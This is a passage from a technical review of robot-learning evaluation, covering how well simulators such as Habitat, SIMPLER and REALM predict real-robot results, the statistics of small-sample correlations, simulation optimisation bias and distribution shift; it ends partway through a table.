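The first comparison used Habitat much as an international navigation challenge had in 2019, apart from changes to match the robot. Simulated and real scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.603 for success weighted by path length, but only 0.18 for plain success.

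Both numbers come from the same policies making the same trips, but they differ greatly because all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated attempt, while real success rates varied widely. Path-weighted success still separated the policies in simulation, since two robots that both arrive can take routes of different lengths. A team that looked only at success rates would have concluded that the simulator was almost useless for comparing these policies, though it did provide some information about them.

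Even a correlation of 0.603 was too low for confident decisions. The simulator put nine of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order by path-weighted success. With only nine policies, the correlation is also uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

### Sliding along walls

Part of the problem was how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the surface instead of stopping. Many simulators and video game engines do this because it makes movement smoother for a human player. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.

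Policies trained with reinforcement learning learned to exploit sliding. A policy could steer into an obstacle at an angle and let the simulator move it around the corner. The software measured the distance covered in that step as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through the wall, so the policy got credit for a shortcut that no physical robot could take.

Kadian and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that such policies fail disastrously in the real world. In the real laboratory, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 for path-weighted success, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. The three policies' dependence on sliding is clearer in a larger set of scanned buildings, used only in simulation. Turning sliding off there, along with the other changes to the test settings, cut their average from 0.61 to 0.34, while the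 average of the other six fell from 0.63 to 0.46. The policies may have needed sliding less in the laboratory because its obstacles were simple boxes.

### Tuning a simulator for predictivity

The team then adjusted the simulator to maximise the correlation. They kept the nine policies and their real scores fixed and tried 22 versions of the simulator, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation was highest with sliding off and no random error.

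| Simulator | Correlation, success | Correlation, path-weighted success | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge settings | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Retuned | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

Once the simulated success rates were no longer bunched near 100%, plain success predicted real results almost as well as the path-weighted score. The earlier difference between the metrics therefore depended on how hard the simulated test was.

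The simulated random errors illustrate the difference between fidelity and predictivity. Adding errors modelled on motion-capture measurements of a LoCoBot didn't improve the correlation, though it might be expected to make the simulator more realistic. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the error model didn't match conditions in their laboratory. Fidelity did matter in the scanned replica, where deleting 5% of the triangles reduced the correlation by 23%.

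The retuned correlations are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the same nine policies that the researchers used to choose the settings. The researchers had only two settings to adjust, which limited the room for overfitting, and turning off sliding has a clear physical justification. A stronger test would have been to predict the scores of new policies before running them on the robot.

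The correlations also come from only one room. In the published scores, the correlation between each policy's real score in the laboratory and its simulated score in the larger set of buildings is 0.74 with the challenge settings, but only 0.24 with the retuned ones. Nobody drove the robot through those buildings, so the retuned simulator's scores there may well be accurate. But scores from one building may not predict how policies rank in another, even in a simulator with high measured predictivity.

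Later researchers relied on the result more broadly. In *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Truong, Chernova and Batra (2020) used transfer between two versions of Habitat as a stand-in for transfer to a robot, because the COVID-19 pandemic limited their robot experiments. They disabled sliding and cited the simulator's high predictivity as support. However, they added sensor noise and movement errors, and nobody had measured predictivity for policies adapted by their new method.

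### Three simulators, five policies and one robot arm

Most studies of how well simulation predicts real performance examine a single simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three: VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM. It matches nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up objects and opening containers, across simulation and a real robot arm, though SIMPLER lacks two of them. It tests five VLA policies: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7.

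The tests introduced four kinds of change, or perturbation. "Vision" changed the lighting or blurred the image, "layout" moved things around, "language" reworded the instruction, and "behaviour" replaced the object with one the policy had not seen. Each policy made 20 simulated attempts and five real ones for every combination of task and perturbation. The team ran 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones in total.

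The table gives the Spearman correlation for each perturbation and the averages of all three measures.

| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | Unseen objects | Average ρ | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |

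REALM has the best averages, but no simulator is best for every type of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real-robot ranking perfectly when the instructions changed, but had no correlation with it when the images changed. A single average would not show this difference, which matters to someone who cares mainly about lighting.

The averages also matter less if a team wants only the best policy. π0.5 ranked first in both VLA-Arena and REALM under all four perturbations. On the real robot, it ranked first under three of them and second under the vision perturbation. The team would have chosen the same policy with either simulator, despite their different correlations.

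### Whether policies fail for the same reasons

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still mislead engineers about what to fix. The researchers therefore checked whether each perturbation did as much harm in simulation as in reality, relative to the others. For a policy with success rate S_d under perturbation d, they defined its sensitivity as

I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min)

where S_max and S_min are the policy's highest and lowest success rates across the perturbations. If a policy succeeds in 80% of attempts under vision changes, 70% under language, 50% under layout and 30% with unseen objects, its sensitivities are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

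| Average sensitivity | Vision | Language | Layout | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested |

Only REALM's ranking of the perturbations by sensitivity matched the real-world ranking. A team using VLA-Arena might have spent its time on layout changes, although unseen objects were the bigger problem on the real robot. However, the sensitivity formula doesn't show how much the perturbations reduce success. A policy whose success rates range from 50% to 52% gets sensitivities from 0 to 1, as does one whose rates range from 10% to 90%.

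The researchers conclude that simulators that rank policies well also tend to reproduce the policies' weaknesses. This is plausible, but they compared only three simulators, and three items fall into any particular order by chance one time in six. The simulators also differ in physics, rendering and objects, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made REALM better.

### Fine-tuning before the test

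The team gave the policies a little extra training on demonstrations recorded in REALM to familiarize them with the simulator. After this training, average ρ rose from 0.700 to 0.875, average MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015, and the average error in the sensitivities fell from 0.110 to 0.041.

The extra training seems to have helped by reducing a handicap that existed only in simulation and affected some policies more than others. Some of the π policies became worse at stacking a cube, so the training did not help by improving the policies at every task.

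Fine-tuning on five demonstrations per task improved several of the measures, and ten gave the best overall agreement. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the sensitivities matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. A policy that has memorised how to pick up the only object on the table can succeed without using the instruction, so rewording the instruction barely affects its performance. The simulated test then misses a weakness that may remain on the real robot.

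The team found the best number of demonstrations by comparing simulated results with real ones. Ten may not be right for a new simulator, and finding out would require some real tests. The simulated score also measures the fine-tuned policy, even if the robot runs the original.

### The correlations that developers report

Developers of other simulators have published higher correlations for their own systems.

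*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated scene from a video of the real one. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a panoramic photograph. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that train robots partly on videos of people.

| System | What the researchers compared | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimFoundry | Five policies on four easier tasks, three policies on three harder ones | 0.911 (mean) | 0.018 |
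| WorldComposer | Four policies at four levels of unfamiliarity, pooled | 0.91 | not reported |
| H2RBench | Four methods on four tasks, pooled | 0.894 | 0.06 |

Such results are much better evidence than realistic-looking images. But several features of a study can produce a high correlation even when the simulator is unreliable for choosing between two particular policies.

### How little five policies can establish

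If a simulator ranks five policies at random, its ranking has an 11.7% chance of reaching a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with the real one. A correlation that high requires the squared rank differences to sum to 6 or less. Of the 120 possible rankings, 14 meet that condition (one has a sum of 0, four have 2, three have 4 and six have 6). If a strong negative correlation would have been equally noteworthy, the probability doubles to 23.3%. Even in the one-sided test, the correlation must be at least 0.9 for its probability under random ranking to fall below the conventional 5%.

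REALM's average correlation of 0.700 is stronger evidence than a single correlation of that size because it covers four perturbations. These aren't four independent tests, though, since they all use the same five policies and REALM ranked them almost identically each time. Shuffling the policies' names in the same way across all four simulated rankings accounts for this. Five of the 120 possible shuffles give an average of at least 0.7, so if the simulated and real rankings were unrelated, a result this high would have a probability of about 4%. For VLA-Arena's 0.575, ten of the 120 shuffles score at least as high, or about 8%. There is therefore moderate evidence that REALM's ranking is related to the real one, but very little that REALM predicts it better than VLA-Arena does.

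A correlation across only three policies is even weaker evidence. If simulated and real scores are unrelated and normally distributed, three policies will still show a Pearson correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. SimFoundry tested only three policies on each of its three harder tasks, but good agreement on all seven tasks is much less likely to be luck.

Chance can also make a good simulator look bad. In the comparison of three simulators, each policy's real score under a perturbation is based on about 45 attempts. If two policies truly succeed in 50% and 55% of attempts, the worse one will score higher in roughly a third of such tests, and even a perfect simulator will appear to rank them wrongly. *RoboWorld* (2026), which tests eight policies inside a neural network that generates the robot's camera images, found that the correlation between simulated and real results rose as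 the number of trials increased. The extra trials also covered more varied scenes and tasks, which the researchers consider important.

### Wide spreads and pooled tasks

Pearson correlation depends on the range of policies as well as the accuracy of the simulator. Suppose that each simulated score equals the real score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the real scores have a standard deviation of σ points, the expected correlation is about

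r = σ / √(σ² + 10²)

The correlation r is 0.95 when σ = 30, as in a mixture of very good and very bad policies, but only 0.45 when σ = 5, as in a set of similar policies. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases. Developers often use a simulator to choose between slightly different versions of one policy, so a correlation measured on a wide mixture will make the simulator look more useful to them than it is.

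Pooling tasks can have the same effect. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts at an easy task and policy B in 80%, but in real attempts A succeeds in 80% and B in 90%. On a hard task, A succeeds in 20% of simulated attempts and B in 10%, but in real attempts A succeeds in 10% and B in 20%. The simulated scores rank the policies in the wrong order on both tasks. Yet r across the four pairs of scores is 0.96, because both policies score much higher on the easy task than on the hard one, in simulation and in reality. The Spearman correlation is 0.6, and MMRV is 0.10.

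H2RBench's correlation of 0.894 pools 16 combinations of method and task. In simulation, the four methods succeeded in 57% to 82% of attempts to put a mug on a plate but only 2% to 35% of attempts to put a toy doughnut on a peg. If the doughnut task is also harder on the real robot, part of the correlation comes from that difference in difficulty. WorldComposer's 0.91 pools familiar scenes and objects with unfamiliar ones, which raises the same concern. A separate correlation for each task or level would remove the effect, but each would have only four points.

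H2RBench's correlation also differs slightly from the others because Xiao and colleagues trained each method twice, using simulated robot demonstrations for the simulated test and real ones for the physical test. It indicates whether a training method that does better in simulation also does better in reality, but gives no direct evidence about whether a particular trained network will keep its rank when it moves to the robot.

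### Scores that are consistently too high

A constant bias doesn't affect any of the three measures, so adding 30 points to every simulated score leaves r, ρ and MMRV unchanged. Compressing the scores towards a high value doesn't change them either. For example, if every simulated success rate equals 80% plus a tenth of the real one, r is exactly 1, but a policy that succeeds in 20% of real attempts scores 82% in simulation.

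*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that simulated and real scores correlate strongly on four tasks, though the simulated scores are slightly higher. Its researchers argue that the simulator is still useful despite this bias, because a policy that is much better in simulation is still likely to be better in reality. That is correct for choosing between policies, but a ranking can't establish whether even the best policy is good enough for a factory that needs a robot to succeed at least 95% of the time.

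The remedy is to report the bias as well. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* reports Pearson correlation, MMRV and the mean bias error, which is the average sim-to-real gap, x_i − y_i. The mean bias error is 0.3 for the four invented policies at the start of this section. Errors in opposite directions can still cancel in this average.

### Who chooses the tasks

Developers who validate their own simulator also choose the tasks, the policies and the metric. Ranawaka and colleagues gave their untuned and fine-tuned policies separate sets of tasks so that the success rates would not be zero. This is sensible, because a task that every policy fails can't be used to rank them. But the correlation was measured on tasks where the policies sometimes succeed, and it may not hold for harder ones.

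They also found that the choice of metric affects how well simulated scores predict real ones. When they scored the separate steps of each task instead of only the final outcome, the mean Pearson correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.95. In a long task, one difficult step can make almost every attempt fail, which hides differences in how well the policies handle the rest. The navigation study also had scores too similar to rank the policies reliably, but there the simulated success rates were too close to 100%.

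The same simulation method can predict real results well in one study and poorly in another. Ranawaka and colleagues tested PolaRiS, a rival to SimFoundry, on their own tasks and found a mean Pearson correlation more than 0.59 below SimFoundry's, or about 0.32 or less. Xiao and colleagues built H2RBench on PolaRiS and reported 0.894, but they had replaced its method of reconstructing scenes, trained policies on demonstrations from the simulator and pooled their tasks. Ranawaka and colleagues tested policies that had never trained in the simulator, so they left out the light fine-tuning that is known to make PolaRiS agree better with reality.

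SIMPLER's results followed a similar pattern. Its developers found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance, but two years later an independent team measured an average correlation of only 0.402. The later tests used different policies and newly built tasks, so they don't refute the original result. They do suggest that users should check a published correlation before relying on it for their own robot.

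Independent benchmarks can reduce developers' influence on the real-world scores. *RoboWorld* compares its simulated results with RoboArena, an existing leaderboard of tests on real robots, so its developers did not produce the real scores. Its ranking closely matched the leaderboard's when GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, scored the simulated attempts. The agreement depends on both the simulator and the automatic judge, so anyone who changes either one will need to measure it again.

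## Why a policy optimised in a simulator scores too well there

A simulator whose errors average out to zero still overrates some policies and underrates others. Its score for a policy will be right on average if engineers pick the policy without looking at the score, but too high on average if they train or choose the policy to get the highest score. This happens because the policies with the highest scores tend to be ones the simulator overrates. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias.

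### Why the bias cannot be negative

As in domain randomisation, the simulator's settings ξ are random draws from some distribution. J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π under settings ξ, and J(π) is its average over the whole distribution. Training can use only a limited number n of settings, so it maximises an estimate:

Ĵ_n(π) = (1/n) Σ J(π, ξ_i)

The simulation optimisation bias is

b = E[max over π of Ĵ_n(π)] − max over π of E[J(π, ξ)]

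The first term is the winning policy's score in the simulators used to optimise it, averaged over all sets of n simulators that could have been drawn. The second is the best true score any policy could achieve.

To see why b can't be negative, take any policy π. Whichever simulators come up, the highest score in them is at least as high as π's score. Averaging both sides over the possible draws gives

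E[max Ĵ_n] ≥ E[Ĵ_n(π)] = J(π)

This holds for every policy, including the one with the highest true score, so b ≥ 0. It is a case of Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function, and the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. The bias is zero only if the same policy scores highest in practically every draw.

The equals sign in the proof depends on the simulators scoring any fixed policy correctly on average. Muratore and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the real system is drawn from the same distribution as the simulators. Unbiased estimates of the physical parameters aren't enough. Suppose a gripper holds an object whenever friction is above 0.4, and the real value is 0.5. Two simulators with friction of 0.3 and 0.7 have the right friction on average, but the gripper drops the object in the first, so it succeeds in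 50% of simulated attempts and all real ones. Such an error can raise or lower a fixed policy's score, and choosing the policy with the highest simulated score then adds an upward bias.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who wants to be thrown as low as possible and can only adjust the spring. The chance of being on Venus is 70%. An optimiser that trains on one randomly drawn planet finds the setting at which that planet's spring has no tension, and predicts a height of 0 m. With the paper's values for gravity and the springs, the best single setting for both planets gives an average height of 30 m, so the bias is 30 m. The optimiser's setting actually gives an average of 64 m, because a setting tuned to one planet works badly on the other. The prediction is therefore 64 m too low, of which 30 m is the bias and 34 m is the difference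 between the chosen setting and the best one. Training on 30 random draws of the planet reduces the bias to about 0.9 m.

### Choosing the best of ten

When engineers pick the policy with the highest simulator score from a list, that score also tends to be too high. Suppose ten policies each have a true success rate of 60%, and a simulator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54σ. If σ is 5 percentage points, the winner scores about 68% on average, although it is no better than the other nine.

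| Number of equally good policies | Average overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

Part of σ comes from running a limited number of rollouts. With 100 rollouts, the standard error for a 60% success rate is about 5 points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.5. The rest comes from errors in the simulator, such as a wrong friction value, which help some policies more than others. Running more rollouts does not reduce this part.

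The table overstates the effect for policies with similar errors, because an error they all share doesn't help any one of them win. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the winner of ten is overrated by about 0.77σ instead of 1.54σ.

Choosing by simulated score is still worthwhile when the policies' true success rates differ. If those rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the errors, the highest-scoring of ten policies scores about 11 points above the average policy. On average, half of that lead is luck, so the team should expect the chosen policy's score to drop by about 5 points but remain above average.

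Engineers make many such choices before publishing a result. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at different stages of training, and keep the one with the highest simulated score. They also compare reward weights, learning rates, ranges of randomisation and random seeds. A team that trains on eight reward functions with five seeds each, and saves 20 checkpoints per run, has 800 candidates. If the errors in their scores were independent, the best candidate would be overrated by about 3.2σ. Neighbouring checkpoints behave almost identically, so the real figure is lower, but readers can't estimate it from a paper that reports only the best score. The highest score from an automated search for reward functions has the same problem, because the search used that score to choose the reward.

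### Faults that training finds

In the ten-policy example, the policies exist before anyone scores them, but reinforcement learning keeps changing a policy in whatever way raises its simulated score. If a fault in the physics raises the score, training can make the policy depend on that fault, as happened with the navigation policies that slid along walls. Such a policy may be overrated by far more than any policy not trained in that simulator.

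Averaging over more rollouts or more simulators makes it less likely that a policy wins by luck, but it doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a fault that all the simulators share. For example, varying the friction or the robot's mass in the navigation simulator would not have removed the sliding.

The formula for b also leaves out any fault that all the simulators share. If every simulator in the distribution lets robots slide along walls, sliding raises both the true average J(π) and the estimate Ĵ_n(π), since both are averages over simulators from that distribution. The bias could then be close to zero for a policy that fails on the real robot. Muratore and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the real system belongs to the distribution.

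### Trading performance against transferability

The idea that optimisation tends to exploit a simulator's faults was around before deep learning became popular in robotics. In *Crossing the reality gap in evolutionary robotics by promoting transferable controllers*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) hypothesised that the reality gap comes mainly from a conflict between performing well in simulation and transferring to the robot. They used evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly modify a population of controllers and keep the fittest. The controllers that are fittest in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models badly, especially highly dynamic ones. For instance, a slow walk might work with a rough model of contact, while a leaping gait could depend on exactly how each foot bounces.

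They therefore gave the algorithm two objectives, fitness in simulation and transferability. The algorithm estimates transferability from the expected disparity between each controller's behaviour in simulation and in reality. It keeps a controller unless another is better on one objective and at least as good on the other, rather than combining the objectives with fixed weights. Suppose gait A walks at 1.0 m/s in simulation with a predicted disparity of 0.6, gait B at 0.7 m/s with a disparity of 0.1, and gait C at 0.6 m/s with a disparity of 0.2. B is faster and more transferable than C, so the algorithm discards C and keeps A and B. An engineer can then decide how much speed to give up for transferability.

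Testing every controller on the robot would take too long, so the algorithm has to predict the disparity between simulation and reality. In *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), Mouret, Koos and Doncieux describe a transferability function, which maps a description of a controller to a score for how well the simulation matches reality. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Muratore, Ramos and colleagues explain that the later version of the method learns this function from the results of running simulated controllers on the real robot.

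Koos and colleagues used their method on a four-legged robot with eight degrees of freedom and found walking controllers that were efficient and transferred well. This result supports the method more than the hypothesis, because rewarding transferability should help no matter what causes the gap. The predicted disparity is also an estimate, so if engineers choose the controller with the lowest prediction, its real disparity will tend to be higher than predicted, for the same reason that the best of ten simulated scores tends to be too high.

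### Stopping when the estimated gap is small

Muratore and colleagues tried to limit the bias without using any real data. They could not calculate b directly, so they worked with the optimality gap, which is how far a candidate policy c falls short of the best possible policy:

OG(c) = max over π of J(π) − J(c)

This is different from the sim-to-real gap, since both scores are averages over the same distribution of simulators. It can be estimated with n newly drawn simulators:

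estimated OG(c) = max over π of Ĵ_n(π) − Ĵ_n(c)

The candidate policy was not trained on these simulators, so its estimated score is right on average. The maximum is too high by b on average. The estimated optimality gap is the maximum minus the candidate's score, so it is also too high by b on average.

As n grows, b and the expected estimate fall or stay the same. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of its average scores over the n + 1 subsets that each leave out one simulator. If a separate policy were optimised for each subset and scored on it, the mean of those scores would be at least as high as the best single policy's score, because the single policy has to do well on all the subsets at once.

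The researchers turned this into a training method called SPOTA. Each round first trains a candidate policy on several random simulators, five in the first round. The method then trains 20 reference policies, each starting from the candidate and learning on its own new set of simulators. It compares the candidate's score with each reference policy's score in that policy's simulators, using the same starting states and sensor noise for both. Resampling the differences in score gives an upper limit on the optimality gap with about 95% confidence. Training stops if this limit is below a threshold. Otherwise, another round begins with more simulators and a new candidate.

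Each round trains 21 policies, only one of which could be deployed, so most of the computing goes into checking that candidate. Muratore and colleagues accept this because if they used all the simulators to train a single policy, they would have no way to estimate its gap.

SPOTA was tested on two machines. One tilts a plate to bring a ball to the centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The threshold was 50 points of return for the plate and 60 for the cart, and the final limits were 46.42 and 55.14. A step earns at most 1 point, so these limits are about 2% to 6% of the highest possible return, depending on whether the return is discounted.

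In simulation, the researchers varied one physical parameter at a time and ran 360 rollouts for each value. Policies trained on a single nominal simulator lost performance when the ball's mass, the friction or the control delay changed. Policies trained with SPOTA kept their performance over a wider range, as did those trained with EPOpt, an existing method that also randomises the simulator but concentrates on the worst outcomes.

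The policies trained in the nominal simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the physical machines they failed in all but two of their ball-balancing trials and in every pole-balancing trial. The policies trained with randomisation transferred in most cases. There were 40 trials per policy with the ball and ten with the pole.

These results are good evidence for randomisation but much weaker evidence for the stopping rule. EPOpt doesn't estimate an optimality gap, and its policies usually transferred too. To isolate the rule's effect, the researchers would have to compare policies trained in the same way but stopped at different estimated gaps.

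The limit may also be too optimistic. The learning algorithm that produces the reference policies can't guarantee to find the best policy, and weak references make the candidate's gap look too small. When a reference does worse than the candidate, the method substitutes a better reference if it has one and otherwise records a gap of zero. SPOTA also checks the limit after every round and stops as soon as it is low enough, which could happen partly by luck. The more rounds it runs, the less justified the nominal 95% confidence in the final limit becomes.

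Every policy had a larger gap on the pole-balancing machine than on the ball-balancing machine. Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was contact between the track and a badly worn plastic gear. Their simulator did not model this contact, so more sampling from the existing simulators would not have accounted for the wear.

### Training in SIMPLER and testing on a robot arm

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, started with a VLA policy already trained on demonstrations recorded on a real robot arm. To compare two training environments, they trained one copy further by reinforcement learning in the SIMPLER simulator and another in a world model, a neural network trained on real robot data that generates video of what would follow from each action. GPT-4o gave a reward of 1 if the generated video showed success and 0 if it showed failure.

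SIMPLER's training tasks included digital twins (simulated copies) of all four real test set-ups, but the world model's training tasks did not include the four test tasks. The table gives success rates on the real arm, with standard errors, from 50 attempts per task.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | After training in SIMPLER | After training in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
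| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Put the aubergine in the sink | 4 ± 4% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
| Put the aubergine in the basket | 8 ± 4% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

Training in SIMPLER raised the average success rate from 28.5% to 45%, so much of what the policy learned there carried over. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the training transferred poorly. That is fair in comparison with the world model, which did much better on three of the tasks.

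The researchers don't report how well the policy did in SIMPLER after training, so it is unclear whether the shortfall came from exploitation of the simulator. If the policy succeeded in 90% of simulated attempts, its simulated score greatly overstated its real-world performance, but if it succeeded in only 40%, it may not have learned the tasks.

The rewards were different too. In SIMPLER, the original policy often moved in the right direction but rarely finished any task except closing the drawer. The learning algorithm runs eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With a reward only for success, a policy that succeeds once in 100 attempts will fail all eight about 92% of the time, leaving nothing to reinforce. Sharma and colleagues therefore added a partial reward of 0.1 for each of five conditions related to grasping and lifting an object,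 alongside a reward of 1 for success, and summed the rewards over all steps.

This gave the algorithm something to learn from, but it may also have changed what the policy learned. A step earns 0.5 if all five conditions hold. If the reward for success is given only once, holding an aubergine in the air for three steps earns more than putting it in the sink. The terms for grasping and lifting also give little guidance on opening a drawer, the one task on which the average result got worse. A badly designed reward could therefore explain part of the shortfall even if SIMPLER's physics were perfect. SIMPLER's artificial images could explain some of it too, since the original policy had learned from real ones, and so could the different sets of tasks that the two copies practised.

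Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit physics that the world model has hallucinated. Adding distracting objects, new instructions and extra tasks to the training raised the success rate from 74% to between 78% and 81%. They measured these gains inside the world model, with a vision-language model again judging success. The starting images were new to the policy, but a policy that had learned to exploit the video generator or the judge could still score well. The real-world trials of the main version show that training in the world model can work, but they don't confirm the extra 4 to 7 points.

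### What each remedy removes

The easiest precaution is to rescore the chosen policy with new rollouts in the same simulator. This removes the advantage the policy gained from luck in a limited number of rollouts. The simulator's own errors remain, so a policy that exploits them will score just as well again.

A second simulator, kept only for testing, can remove more of the excess. In the ten-policy example, the winner averaged 68% when its true success rate was 60%. If the second simulator's errors are independent of the first's, the winner will average 60% in the second. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will average about 64%. The score will also drop if the policy exploits a quirk that only the first simulator has.

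Physics engines differ enough for a second one to be useful. The review by Muratore and colleagues reports notable differences when researchers moved policies between the Vortex and Bullet engines, and lists friction and contact models among the usual causes. But engines can share weaknesses. In a 2019 comparison with motion-capture recordings of a real robot, also described in the review, five engines modelled the robot's own movement accurately but did worse when it interacted dynamically with objects. A second engine may therefore fail to expose a grasp or push that works only in simulation.

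The second simulator also must not be used to choose the policy. If a team tests ten policies there and keeps the best, that policy's score will also tend to be too high, because it was selected as the maximum. The team could train on both simulators, which would make it harder for the policy to exploit a fault in just one of them, but the team would then need a third simulator for an independent test.

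Randomising the simulator during training reduces the errors that a policy can exploit. If the simulators' errors are independent, averaging a policy's score over 25 of them cuts the standard deviation of its error from σ to σ/5. The best-scoring of ten policies is then overrated by about 0.31σ instead of 1.54σ. Averaging does not reduce errors that all 25 simulators share.

Procedurally generated scenes do something similar for objects and layouts. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built a simulator called EgoGym to score checkpoints while they trained policies to pick up objects and to open and close doors and drawers. EgoGym draws on 915 objects for the picking task, generates doors and drawers with random dimensions, and varies textures and distracting objects. They argue that this variety makes the simulated score hard to overfit. The variety should stop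 a team from favouring a checkpoint that happens to suit one mug on one table. But all the scenes use the same physics engine, so a checkpoint that benefits from the engine's contact model could benefit in every scene.

EgoGym had another safeguard. Its policies learned only from demonstrations people recorded in the real world, so training could not exploit the simulator. The researchers could still favour policies that scored too well in it when they chose checkpoints, set grasping thresholds and revised their data. To check for this, they had an evaluator who did not know the simulated results test four checkpoints for the picking task. The results of the 250 real runs agreed well with those of 5,000 simulated episodes. Cui and colleagues report that their picking policy succeeded 83% of the time on the real robot and 80% in EgoGym, so there is no sign of an inflated score, though the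 objects and scenes differed.

Testing the selected policy in the real world is the only remedy that also works when every simulator shares the same fault. If the team commits to a policy before the trials begin, its success rate in them is an unbiased estimate of its true success rate under the test conditions, however much the simulator overrated it. The trials don't repair a policy that has learned to exploit a simulator, but they measure how much performance it loses in the real world.

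A team can reintroduce the bias if it also uses real trials to choose a policy. Suppose it tests ten finalists on the robot, 20 times each, and every finalist has a true success rate of 50%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest-scoring finalist will score around 67% on average. To get an unbiased figure, the team has to test the winner again and count only the new trials.

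## Whether a score holds outside the training distribution

New trials of a chosen policy give an unbiased estimate of its success rate, but only for the conditions of those trials. If a robot succeeds in 95% of attempts on a laboratory table, that figure is an average over the objects, positions and lighting in the laboratory. It may not hold in a kitchen, where these are different.

Write c for one complete set of conditions: the starting state, the dynamics (friction, masses, delays), the appearance of the scene and the task. If m(π, c) is the chance that policy π succeeds under c, its score over a distribution D of conditions is

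M_D(π) = E[m(π, c)], with c drawn from D

The policy learns from one distribution, evaluators test it on another, and users may run it on a third. The same policy can score differently on each.

If we know how often new conditions occur in use, we can sometimes calculate limits on how much a score will change. Suppose a policy succeeded in 95% of test attempts, and conditions in use match the test except that 10% of attempts involve something the test never included. The familiar attempts contribute 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 percentage points to the overall success rate and the others contribute between 0 and 10, so the overall rate lies between 85.5% and 95.5%. This calculation doesn't estimate the success rate under the new conditions, which could be zero.

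### New draws, wider values and new factors

Wu and colleagues trained their walking policy with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.5 and up to 5 kg of extra weight. A floor with a coefficient of 0.73 and a load of 2.1 kg may never have occurred together in training, but both values are within range, so the combination is a new draw from the training distribution. Wet tiles with a coefficient of 0.1 would fall outside the training range for friction, a factor that training did vary. If every simulated floor was rigid, a mattress would introduce a factor that training never varied, the softness of the floor.

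A policy's average score in the training simulator is a reasonable forecast of its score on new draws from the same simulator, provided that training covered enough draws. If a factor such as friction may go beyond its training range, engineers can at least plot success against it and check whether success is already falling near the edge of the range. There is no such trend for a factor that never varied in training, and nothing in training discourages the policy from depending on its fixed value. If the camera never moves, for example, a policy can learn to reach for a particular place in the image instead of working out where the object is. Domain randomisation helps by varying such factors during training, but someone has to think of them first.

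A score may not hold even when every factor is within its training range, because some combinations of values are extremely rare. If ten factors vary independently and uniformly, the chance that all ten fall in the top tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion, so training will almost certainly never include such a combination.

Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies at camera angles inside and outside the training range. They trained simulated robots to move using camera images, and each episode used a random camera angle of up to 45 degrees to either side. Their main test used five angles within that range. In another test, they limited training to about 34 degrees and tested a walking robot at 45. Their method did better than two alternatives in both tests. But its policy receives the camera angle as an input,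 and a robot would not have the new angle if someone knocked its camera out of place.

### Real tests can be familiar and simulated tests unfamiliar

Whether a test is real and whether it lies outside the training distribution are separate questions.

| | Inside the training distribution | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated test | New random starting positions in the training simulator | The same simulator with the camera moved |
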